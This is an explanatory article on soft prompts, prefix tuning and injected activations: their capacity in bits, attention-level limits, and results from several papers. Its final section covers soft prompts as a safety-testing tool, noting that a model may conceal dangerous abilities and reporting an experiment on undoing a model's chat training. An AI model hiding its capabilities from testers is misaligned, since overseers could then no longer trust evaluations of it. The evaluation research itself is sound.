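# How much soft prompts and injected activations can tell a language model, and how well they steer or read it

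## Vectors as inputs: soft prompts, injected activations and their size in bits

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People usually control such a model with words. The network first converts the words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on the vectors. The same arithmetic works on vectors that correspond to no word, so researchers train or compute a vector, place it at the model's input or partway through its layers, and measure how the output changes. The model is called frozen because its weights, the billions of numbers set during its original training, stay unchanged.

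Such vectors are used to steer a model's behaviour, replace long instructions, and make a model describe the content of its own internal state in words. How well these uses work depends on how much information a vector can hold and how much of it the model can use, which is usually far less.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The number of components in that vector is the model's width, d. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists widths of 1,600 for GPT-2, 4,096 for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and 16,384 for the version with 405 billion. A text of ten tokens enters the network as ten vectors, one at each position in the sequence. Each position holds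 one vector at each layer.

Most large language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers (32 of them in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3), and each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds something to it:

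x ← x + Attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)

x ← x + FeedForward(x)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum x the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It equals the embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer subtracts it. The value of the residual stream at a given layer and position is an activation. Elhage and colleagues also found that word embeddings in wide models occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them free for the layers to store information. A vector that doesn't have to be a word embedding can use those other dimensions too.

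After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the block's copy of the activation to a standard length, so the block responds mainly to the activation's direction. Making an injected vector ten times longer therefore makes its direction dominate whatever else is in the stream at that position, but doesn't make its effect ten times larger.

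### How attention carries a vector to later positions

The feed-forward block works on each position by itself, so only attention moves information between positions. At every position the layer multiplies the activation by trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key gives a score for the pair. The softmax turns all of position i's scores into weights that sum to one, and position i receives the sum of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

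Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + M) V

dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training makes almost no progress. The mask M is zero for a position itself and everything before it, and minus infinity for everything after it, so later positions get a weight of exactly zero.

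Suppose someone changes the vector xⱼ at position j by δ. Each layer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as the sum of aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O over all j up to i, where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, W_V extracts the value, and W_O writes it back into the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the change therefore arrives at position i as aᵢⱼ δ W_V W_O. It also alters position j's key, and with it the attention weights. A single head carries only a small part of the vector. Elhage and colleagues put the typical size of a head at 64 or 128 dimensions, against thousands in the residual stream of a large model. The contents of a wide vector reach later positions in parts, through many heads in many layers.

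A vector in a language model can affect only its own position and later ones, and only the layers after the point where it enters. A vector at the first input position can therefore affect every layer at every later position. One added after layer 20 of 32 can affect only the last twelve layers. Only the last position can draw on the entire input, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies a 32-layer model of width 4,096, treats it as the natural place for any computation that depends on the full text.

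### Soft prompts, prefixes and injected activations

Methods of inserting a vector into a language model differ in whether training finds the vector or a model computes it from text, whether it enters at the input or at an inner layer, and whether it replaces what would otherwise be there or is added to it.

A soft prompt consists of learned vectors that a model receives as input in place of word embeddings. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, represent it as a matrix P with p rows of d numbers each, and place it before the embedded text X to form the input [P; X]. They use ordinary gradient-based training but adjust only P. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers.

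*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) also adds positions in front of the text, but it trains the activations there at every layer. The model copies these activations from a trained matrix instead of computing them from a token and everything to its left. In practice the matrix holds the keys and values that attention uses. If keys and values are as wide as the residual stream, one prefix position has 2·n·d free numbers, where n is the number of layers and d is the width of the residual stream. With 32 layers, that is 64 times as many as in one soft-prompt vector. Li and Liang argue that learned input embeddings are strictly more expressive than a prompt of real words and less expressive than intervention at all layers.

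Activation injection means adding a vector to one of a model's activations, or replacing the activation with a vector, while the model is running. The added vector is usually a steering vector, a direction often computed as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. Researchers add it at a chosen strength to make a behaviour more or less likely. Replacement is common when the aim is to read an activation. The researcher takes the activation from one run and substitutes it for the activation at a neutral placeholder token in a second prompt, hoping that the model's continuation will describe what it encodes.

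Adding a vector to an activation keeps what earlier layers computed at that position, while replacing the activation discards most of it. Some of the information survives replacement because later positions have already used the old activation in the layers below.

| Channel | Usual origin of the vectors | Point of entry | Operation | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt of k vectors | training | input | takes the place of word embeddings | k·d |
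| Prefix of k positions | training | attention in all n layers | takes the place of computed keys and values | up to 2·n·k·d |
| One steering vector at k positions | computed from activations | an inner layer | adds to the activations | d |
| Activations at k placeholder tokens | computed from a text | usually an inner layer | replaces the activations or adds to them | up to k·d |

These are the usual cases, but the categories are not strict. For example, a second network, called an encoder, can compute a soft prompt from a text in one pass, and optimisation can find a steering vector.

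### Positions are not independent vectors

The number of positions a method acts on can differ from the number of independent vectors it inserts. Adding one steering vector at 100 positions means choosing d numbers, where d is the model's width, while training a soft prompt of 100 vectors means choosing 100d. At a width of 4,096, that is 4,096 numbers for the steering vector and 409,600 for the soft prompt. Letting the steering vector's strength vary by position adds only 99 more numbers.

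Adding the same vector at every position makes its direction available at each one, including the positions of newly generated tokens. A single injection at an earlier position can affect those tokens only through attention. The resulting activations differ from one another because each position already had its own contents, but those differences come from the text. The intervention adds the same d numbers each time, so repeating the vector doesn't increase the information it carries.

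Vectors computed from text need a further correction, because the text limits how much information they can carry. The activations at 100 positions hold 100d numbers, or 409,600 for d = 4,096, but the model computed all of them from 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,256, each token carries at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits, so the activations can carry at most about 1,700 bits about the text. Trained vectors do not have this limit, because training can set every component separately.

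### The raw storage bound

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give a simple ceiling on what one input vector could store. A vector of d components at b bits each has d·b bits, so it can take at most 2^(d·b) distinct values. There are |V|^L token sequences of length L over a vocabulary of size |V|. A deterministic procedure cannot produce more distinct outputs than it has distinct inputs, so if every sequence of length L is to have a vector of its own, then |V|^L ≤ 2^(d·b). Taking logarithms gives

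L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

A vector with d = 2,048 and 16-bit numbers has 32,768 bits, which is about 1,931 tokens at 16.97 bits per token. For d = 4,096, it has 65,536 bits, or about 3,862 tokens. Each component therefore has slightly fewer bits than one token, and using k independent vectors multiplies this upper limit by k.

The bound applies to arbitrary sequences of tokens. Real text is far more predictable, and a vector only has to supply what the model could not have predicted. If the model needs 4 bits per token to encode a text instead of 17, then 32,768 bits could in principle encode 8,192 tokens of it. If the model has memorised a passage, a short hint could be enough to make it produce even more tokens.

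In the other direction the bound is very generous. Storing the same vector at 32 bits per component doubles it on paper and gives the frozen model almost nothing new to work with. Two vectors that differ only in the last bit of one component will nearly always lead to the same output: the difference has to survive normalisation, rounding, and passage through dozens of layers, and then be large enough to change which token comes out on top. If the model could tell apart only 16 levels of each component, that would be 4 usable bits, and the ceiling at d = 4,096 would fall from 3,862 tokens to about 966. (Sixteen is an illustration. Nobody reads the number of usable levels off the architecture; it takes experiments.)

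Results also depend on how well the search for a vector works. An optimiser adjusts the vector in small steps that reduce the error, and it may stall. Li and Liang found training a prefix directly so unstable that they trained it through an auxiliary network, which they discarded afterwards. An encoder's task is harder because it must produce a good vector for an unfamiliar text at the first attempt. Kuratov and colleagues put the best lossless compression by encoders at roughly ten tokens per vector, while optimising separately for each text reached 1,568 tokens in a single vector of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A low result can therefore mean that the vector lacks capacity, that the model cannot use that capacity, or that the search was poor.

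### Cross-entropy, teacher forcing and greedy decoding

The usual measure of what a vector achieves is cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half, 2 bits when it is a quarter, and 10 bits when it is about one in a thousand. The cross-entropy of a text is the sum of these losses over its tokens, though many researchers report the average per token. Training a soft prompt means reducing this number.

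Take the invented three-token text "Anna sold bread", and score it with and without a learned vector in front.

| Correct token | Probability without the vector | Cost | Probability with the vector | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/64 | 6 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| sold | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| bread | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Total | | 13 bits | | 4 bits |

The vector lowers the cross-entropy by 9 bits, and this drop is its information gain on the text.

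The table uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. The probability of "bread" is therefore its probability after "Anna sold". Suppose that with the vector in place, "Anna" and "bread" are the most probable tokens at their positions, but after "Anna" the model gives "baked" a probability of one half and "sold" a quarter. Teacher-forced accuracy is then two out of three.

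Greedy decoding gives the model no such help. At each step, the model adds its most probable token to the text and predicts the next token from the result. In the example, it produces "Anna" and then "baked". The most probable token after "Anna baked" may well be "cakes", in which case only one of the three tokens is right, even though the vector and the model are unchanged.

Teacher forcing and greedy decoding agree when every teacher-forced first choice is correct, because greedy decoding then never leaves the correct text. Even a few wrong first choices can make their results differ greatly. If each prediction had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, greedy decoding would produce 100 tokens without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Cross-entropy can be a misleading guide to these results, because greedy decoding depends only on which token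 ranks first. A correct token with 49% probability adds barely more than one bit of cross-entropy, but greedy decoding misses it if another token has 51%. A correct token with 10% probability adds over three bits, yet greedy decoding still picks it if no other token has more than 9%.

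## Prompt tuning and prefix tuning: what a few learned vectors can change

At the start of 2021, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means continuing to train all of its weights on examples of the task. Each task then needed its own copy of the model, which for GPT-3 meant 175 billion weights. Users could instead write instructions and a few examples into GPT-3's prompt, but the results were worse. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, Lester and colleagues cite a score of 71.8 for GPT-3 prompted this way and 89.3 for a fine-tuned T5 model with one sixteenth as many weights.

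Li and Liang proposed prefix tuning in January 2021 to get the quality of fine-tuning without the copies. They used GPT-2 to turn data tables into sentences and another model, BART, to summarise news articles. For an input x with the correct output y, training adjusts the prefix to maximise

Σₜ log p(yₜ | prefix, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning maximises the same sum by changing the weights instead. The version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so one prefix position holds 2 · 24 · 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. The default prefix of ten positions holds 491,520. Li and Liang report about 250,000 numbers for two of their table datasets and 500,000 for the third, or roughly 0.1% of the model.

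Prefix tuning matched fine-tuning at turning tables into text. On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, it scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references on a scale from 0 to 100, and fine-tuning scored 68.2. On WebNLG, fine-tuning scored slightly higher on topics seen in training (64.2 to 62.9), but prefix tuning scored much higher on new ones (45.6 to 27.7). Prefix tuning did worse than fine-tuning at summarisation. A prefix with 0.1% as many numbers as the model scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, and one with 2% scored 36.05, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning.

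Lester and colleagues simplified the method three months later with prompt tuning, which trains only a soft prompt and doesn't need Li and Liang's auxiliary network. They used T5, a family of models in five sizes, with 100 vectors by default, and trained for 30,000 steps on 32 examples at a time.

T5 had learned to fill in gaps marked by special tokens, and this behavior was hard to override with a prompt alone. Lester and colleagues therefore first trained all the weights for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text. They did this once and used the same frozen model for every task.

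Model size made the largest difference. Prompt tuning did much worse than fine-tuning in small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, prompt tuning matched even a model fine-tuned on all the tasks together. Small models also did much better when the learned vectors started as embeddings of real words or of the possible answers rather than as random numbers, but this difference disappeared in the largest model.

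### How many vectors a task needs

Lester and colleagues trained prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors for each model size. Most of the models needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest gave strong results with just one. None gained much from more than 20. In the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, Lialin, Deshpande and Rumshisky (2023) read the same experiment as showing that the 11-billion-weight model scores as well with 5 vectors as with 150, while T5-Large stops improving at about 20. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce a given behaviour. Later work used this idea to measure behaviours by prompt length.

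The learned vectors also suggest spare capacity. When Lester and colleagues looked up the word embeddings closest to each vector in a 100-vector prompt, they often found that several vectors had the same nearest words. They suggest that either the prompt has more room than the task needs or the model has trouble tying information to one particular position in the prompt.

Li and Liang found a similar limit, with performance rising up to a prefix length of 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries, then falling slightly. Longer prefixes fitted the training examples better but did worse on new ones, which means they were overfitting.

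Their other comparisons show how much the results depend on which layers the vectors enter. In one, they trained vectors only at the input, as in prompt tuning. In another, they used vectors at every layer but placed them between the table and the output instead of in front of both.

| Learned vectors | Numbers kept after training | BLEU on E2E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the input | 1,024 | 48.1 |
| 10 at the input | 10,240 | 62.2 |
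| 20 at the input | 20,480 | 61.9 |
| 1 position, all layers, after the table | 49,152 | 67.9 |
| 10 positions, all layers, after the table | 491,520 | 67.2 |
| Prefix, all layers, in front of the table | about 250,000 | 69.7 |

In this small model, access to the inner layers helped more than extra positions at the input. Going from one input vector to ten added 14 points, but going from ten to twenty added nothing. A single position with trainable values at every layer beat twenty input vectors. It also had more than twice as many trainable values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but the lack of improvement from ten to twenty vectors makes it unlikely that the number of values alone explains the difference.

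None of these experiments shows how much information a vector can hold, because a model that can already answer comprehension questions may need only a few bits of information about which kind of answer to give.

### One vector against one token

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines how much a vector can do in principle. A deterministic model with a vocabulary of V tokens can produce at most V different texts from a one-token prompt, while a single vector can take far more than V values. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer that can use these extra values to produce any of the V^N texts of length N, depending on which single vector it is given.

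The vector has N components, one for each token of the desired text. If the i-th token is number Yᵢ in the vocabulary, the i-th component is (Yᵢ − 1)/V, which is always at least 0 and less than 1. With V = 4 and N = 3, the text made of tokens 3, 1 and 4 becomes the vector (0.5, 0, 0.75). The transformer reads it as follows:

1. One attention head copies the vector from the first position to the current one. Another head supplies a vector with a 1 in the place of the token now due and 0 elsewhere. For the first token, their sum is (1.5, 0, 0.75).
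2. The next layer subtracts 1 from every component and sets negative results to zero, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0). Only the component for the current token can survive this step, because all the others started below 1.
3. Adding up the components gives the single number 0.5.
4. A last layer turns this number into V scores, one for each token, using V straight lines. Each line is the tangent to the curve (x − ½)² at the value that stands for its token. A tangent to this curve touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else, so at x = 0.5 the line for token 3 is the highest.

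The model adds token 3 to its output and repeats the procedure for the next component. With this four-token vocabulary, one vector can select any of 4³ = 64 texts, whereas one token can select only 4. The construction also reaches the raw storage bound exactly, because each component has V levels, or log₂ V bits, and encodes one token.

Petrov and colleagues extend the idea to prompts that control how a model responds to a user. If the vocabulary has V tokens, and the user and the model each write one token, there are V^V possible rules for choosing the reply. A prompt of one ordinary token can select at most V of these rules, while one vector of width V can select any of them, because each component can encode the reply to a different user token.

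A model trained on text contains nothing like this decoder. Petrov and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They found that its single-token prompts led to 24,426 different completions. By varying the first input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences. That is more than the 32,000 completions that single-token prompts could produce at most, but far fewer than the roughly 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of that length. Their search was not exhaustive, so 46,812 is a minimum.

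### What a prefix cannot change in an attention head

The constructed transformer has weights designed for the purpose, but Petrov and colleagues also derive a limit from the softmax in the attention formula for models whose weights are already fixed.

Take one attention head at position i, and write sᵢⱼ for the score between its query and the key at position j. Without a prefix, the weight on position j is

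aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

where r runs over the positions of the text that i can draw on. The head's output is tᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ is the value at position j. A prefix position with value v₀ and score sᵢ₀ adds one term to the denominator:

a′ᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₀) + Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ))

The numerator is the same as before. If αᵢ is the weight that the prefix position receives, the text positions share the remaining 1 − αᵢ in their old proportions, so that a′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) aᵢⱼ. The new output is

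t′ᵢ = αᵢ v₀ + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

With a prefix of length one, an attention head's output at position i is a weighted mix of its old output and a fixed vector v₀. The text affects the weight on v₀, αᵢ, but not the direction of v₀. A token that received three times as much weight as another without the prefix still does with it. Fine-tuning has neither restriction, because it can change the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values.

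To see what this rules out, suppose a text has two tokens whose scores have exponentials of 3 and 1, and the prefix's score has an exponential of 4.

| Position | exp(score) | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 4 | none | 0.5 | (−1, 5) |
| Token 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | (4, 0) |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | (0, 4) |

Without the prefix, the output is 0.75 · (4, 0) + 0.25 · (0, 4) = (3, 1). With it, the output is 0.5 · (−1, 5) + 0.5 · (3, 1) = (1, 3). Fine-tuning the head to reverse its weights, to 0.25 on token 1 and 0.75 on token 2, would also give (1, 3), so for this text the prefix has the same effect as a new attention pattern.

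Now take a second text with the same scores but with the two values exchanged. The original output is (1, 3), and reversed attention would give (3, 1). The prefix gives 0.5 · (−1, 5) + 0.5 · (1, 3) = (0, 4), which is a move in the wrong direction. A better choice of prefix would not help. To be right on both texts, it would have to satisfy

α v₀ + (1 − α)(3, 1) = (1, 3)

α v₀ + (1 − α)(1, 3) = (3, 1)

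Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 − α)(2, −2) = (−2, 2), so 1 − α would have to be −1, which is impossible because a share of attention cannot be negative.

A longer prefix adds more fixed vectors. With k positions, the added term can vary along up to k dimensions, provided that different texts distribute attention among those positions differently. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-position prefix for GPT-2 on an emotion-classification dataset and found that this mostly didn't happen. In the first layer, the ten positions received nearly constant shares of attention whatever the text, so together they acted as a single vector. In the third layer, the shares of three positions varied strongly. The prefix had far fewer than ten effective directions in these layers, which fits the small gains from length in the earlier experiments.

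The limit holds exactly within one layer, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed both formulas on a head in LLaMA's first layer. The next layer computes its scores from outputs that the prefix has already shifted. If μ is the shift vector and H is the matrix that turns two activations into a score, then in a simplified model without feed-forward blocks the new score between positions i and j is, up to a constant scale,

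αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ + (1 − αᵢ)αⱼ tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The relative attention among the text tokens can now change, because the third term raises or lowers the score of each position j according to the content at j. The last term is the only one that compares the contents of i and j, and it still uses the old matrix H. The prefix therefore cannot supply a new rule for that comparison, whereas fine-tuning can, by replacing H.

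### Tasks a prefix can and cannot teach

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that they trained from scratch, which let them know exactly which skills each model had.

A model with one layer and one attention head was trained to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a prefix of one position instead scored 0%. The prefix failed because the model still attended to the smallest remaining digits first, as its attention weights show.

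Another model with one layer and four heads learned four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit, and adding 2 to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so its output followed one of them more or less at random and was correct for each task about a quarter of the time. Prefixes trained for the individual tasks raised accuracy to between 90% and 98%. The model already had heads suited to all four tasks, so a prefix only had to shift the activations by a fixed amount for the feed-forward block to produce the right one of the available answers. In plots of the activations, the inputs formed a separate cluster for each prefix.

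A prefix could also combine skills the model had already learned. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a ten-position prefix reached 93% on sorting and then adding 1, which the model had never seen as a single task. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs in the sequence. Even a two-layer transformer with two heads can do this exactly, but none of the four training tasks required counting.

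In a four-layer model, Petrov and colleagues compared a prefix of 12 positions with LoRA, a method that changes the model's weights by adding matrices with few trainable parameters. LoRA reached 92% on counting and the prefix 0%. Both had the same number of trainable parameters, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the prefix's failure.

These models are tiny, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to large ones. A model trained on most of the public internet has many more skills to select and combine, so fewer practical tasks should require an entirely new skill. That would explain why prompt tuning can match fine-tuning on SuperGLUE even though it fails to teach a toy model to count.

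### Why prompts can still approximate any function

Other theorems seem to contradict this limit. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang et al., 2023), *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024), and *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu et al., 2025) prove that a prompt or prefix can make a suitably built transformer approximate any well-behaved function as closely as desired. Roughly, a function is well behaved if a small change in its input never makes its output jump.

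The formula for a single head already suggests how this is possible. Give the prefix many positions, with scores so high that the text receives almost no attention. The output at position i is then close to

Σⱼ wⱼ(xᵢ) vⱼ

where j runs over the prefix, vⱼ is the value at prefix position j, and the weight wⱼ depends on the activation xᵢ. Each prefix position can serve as one entry in a table. If the keys are arranged so that a given activation puts nearly all its weight on the right entry, the head looks up the answer for that activation. With more entries, the approximation gets finer. The relative attention among the text tokens has not changed at all; it has become irrelevant, because the tokens receive almost none.

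Such a table responds only to the activation at one position. To compute something that depends on several tokens, the frozen model must already have heads that bring their contents together without mixing them up, which is part of what "suitably built" means. The sorting experiment does not contradict the universality theorems. The theorems establish only that some frozen transformer exists for which every function has a prompt, while the experiment involved one particular transformer and a function for which training found no prompt. Petrov and colleagues had themselves described an extreme case in 2023, in which a feed-forward block in the frozen model multiplies everything by zero, so the input is lost and no prefix can recover it.

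The two kinds of result also differ in prefix size. If an activation varies along six dimensions and the table needs ten entries along each, the prefix needs a million positions. For the sorting task, a table with one entry for every sequence of ten digits from 0 to 7 would have 8¹⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, while the experiment used a prefix of one position. Even where a suitable prefix exists, gradient-based training may not find it. The 2023 experiments are therefore the better guide to what training a few vectors can achieve in a pretrained model, even though their models were small.

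### One vector computed from the input

All of these methods use the same learned vectors for every text. Capsule Prompt-Tuning, introduced by Liu, Liang and colleagues in *All You Need is One* (2025), instead uses a vector that depends on the input. In the formula for a single head, this makes v₀ a function of the text, so the added term no longer has a fixed direction. The vector still cannot change the proportions of attention among the text tokens within that layer.

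The idea came from a test with no further training. Liu and colleagues took T5-Base, a model with 220 million weights, and a prompt they had already trained, with ten vectors at every layer. They averaged the input into one vector and placed it in front, which raised accuracy on two SuperGLUE tasks. When they averaged the input into two, three, four or ten vectors instead, accuracy gradually declined and fell below that of the original prompt.

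Capsule Prompt-Tuning trains one vector pᵢ for each layer i and adds it to an average of the current activations:

S₁ = p₁ + mean(E)

Sᵢ = pᵢ + mean(Sᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ₋₁) for every later layer

E is the input embeddings, Hᵢ₋₁ is the text's activations after the previous layer, and Sᵢ₋₁ is the extra position's activation after that layer. The "one" in the title means one position, with a separate learned vector at every layer. T5-Base has 12 encoder layers and a width of 768, so the method trains 9,216 numbers, or about 0.004% of the model.

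Liu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary prompt tuning and with P-Tuning v2, which learns fixed vectors at every layer and trains about 0.5% as many parameters as the model has. The scores are averages over six SuperGLUE tasks.

| Model | One input-dependent vector per layer | Prompt tuning | P-Tuning v2 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 77.51 | 72.13 | 76.94 | 77.85 |
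| T5-Large | 84.03 | 78.16 | 83.79 | 83.60 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 67.51 | 59.07 | 61.06 | not given |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 63.17 | 58.74 | 61.35 | not given |

Capsule Prompt-Tuning's lead over P-Tuning v2 on the T5 models is small. On T5-Base, it comes mainly from the two tasks with the fewest training examples, 250 and 400, while P-Tuning v2 is ahead on three of the other four. The evidence is stronger that Capsule Prompt-Tuning matches P-Tuning v2 on these models while training less than a hundredth as many numbers. Its lead on Llama is much larger, but the fixed prompts did poorly on that model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they scored between 61% and 63%, about what a model would get by always answering yes, while Capsule Prompt-Tuning scored 77%.

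Adding positions didn't help this method either. Two input-dependent vectors per layer did about as well as one, and longer prompts did worse, with the Llama average falling from 67.51 to 59.38. Liu and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector per layer, which keeps the number of positions the same but doesn't depend on the input. On CB, a task about whether one statement follows from another, the input-dependent version scored 6.73 points higher on T5-Base, so most of the benefit there came from what the vector contained.

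Attention patterns also differed. When attention in T5-Base was averaged over all heads and encoder layers, fixed prompt positions attended mostly to one another and little to the text. Input tokens gave little weight to the fixed prompt but much more to the input-dependent position, which attended heavily to tokens that mark the structure of the input, such as the label "sentence 1:". Liu and colleagues call this position an attention anchor and credit it with the gain in accuracy. Their evidence is correlational, because the averaged vector changes both the attention weights and the information available to the model.

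Another possible cause in Llama is that a vector at the front that averages the whole input gives every token some information about the text after it, which the attention mask normally hides.

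## Soft prompts as a measure of what a model can be made to do

Lester and colleagues found a link between model size and prompt length. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) builds on this link. It measures how far a model is from a behaviour by the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to produce it.

The intended use is safety testing. If a tester cannot get a dangerous behaviour out of a model, the model may lack the ability or be concealing it, or the tester may not have found the right words. Training a soft prompt with gradients searches more thoroughly than a person writing prompts, because it uses the model's weights to calculate how to change each component of the prompt's vectors. Nordby avoids LoRA and prefix tuning because they intervene inside the network, and so might add an ability that no input could have brought out.

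Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of model M on task data D after training a soft prompt of n vectors. The conditional distance is the smallest n that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Many tasks have no natural threshold. For these, Nordby uses conditional saturation, the smallest n at which one more vector would lower the loss by no more than a small amount ε:

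S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would make every improvement count as saturation. Suppose the losses with 0, 1, 2 and 3 vectors are 3.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.65. With T = 1.5, the conditional distance is 1, and with ε = 0.1, saturation occurs at 2 vectors.

### Prompts that depend on a condition

Some tasks have settings that vary from one example to the next. The moves in a chess game, for instance, depend on how strong the players are. In Nordby's conditional soft prompts, small networks compute the vectors from numbers that describe the setting:

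1. The researcher writes the condition as a short list of numbers, c. For one chess game this is (0.644, 0.649), which stands for player ratings of 2288 and 2298.
2. Each soft-prompt position has its own feedforward network, whose first matrix turns c into 128 numbers.
3. A smooth nonlinear function called Mish transforms each of the 128 numbers.
4. A second matrix turns the result into a vector as wide as a word embedding.
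5. The frozen model receives this vector at that position. Training sends the error back through the frozen model and adjusts only the small networks.

For position i, the vector is

eᵢ = Bᵢ · Mish(Aᵢc + aᵢ) + bᵢ

where training finds the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ and the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ. New ratings then give new vectors without further training. With only two numbers in c, each vector can move over a surface of at most two dimensions, so the condition itself carries little information. The small network, however, has about 129 times as many trainable numbers as a plain soft-prompt vector. Counting positions treats the two as equal, which makes distances measured with conditional prompts hard to compare with the others.

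### From repeating a word to playing chess

Nordby tested five tasks on Pythia, a family of small language models, and a sixth on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The losses are cross-entropies on new data, apparently in nats (1.44 bits each). The columns give the number of soft-prompt vectors.

| Task | Model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | Pythia, 410 million | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
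| Repeating a one-token string | Pythia, 410 million | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a nine-token string | Pythia, 410 million | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skipping 8 tokens ahead | Pythia, 70 million | 27.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.75 |
| Skipping 8 tokens ahead | Pythia, 410 million | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Undoing chat training | TinyLlama, chat version | 2.3342 | 2.3535 | 2.3071 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |
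| Finding a path on a board | Pythia, 410 million | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting chess moves | Pythia, 160 million | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Soft prompts did not improve Pythia's predictions of ordinary text from the collection it was trained on. Nordby expected this, because training had already optimised the model for that task. A large improvement could have indicated that the model normally predicts worse than it can.

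Repetition was the easiest behaviour to obtain. One vector was almost enough to make a model repeat a single token, while the nine-token string "the great and terrible meowster jones" took 64. A model couldn't predict which string Nordby had chosen, so the prompt had to supply the string as well as start the repetition. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, specifying nine arbitrary tokens takes about 140 bits. Part of the increase in vectors therefore comes from specifying the string and doesn't measure how accessible repetition is.

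The skipping task shows how a falling loss can mislead. If the losses are in natural logarithms, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The smallest model's loss fell from 27.8 to 9.75, a large drop that still left it only slightly better than uniform guessing. Nordby saw no clear pattern in the outputs and suspects that the prompt pushed the model towards common tokens.

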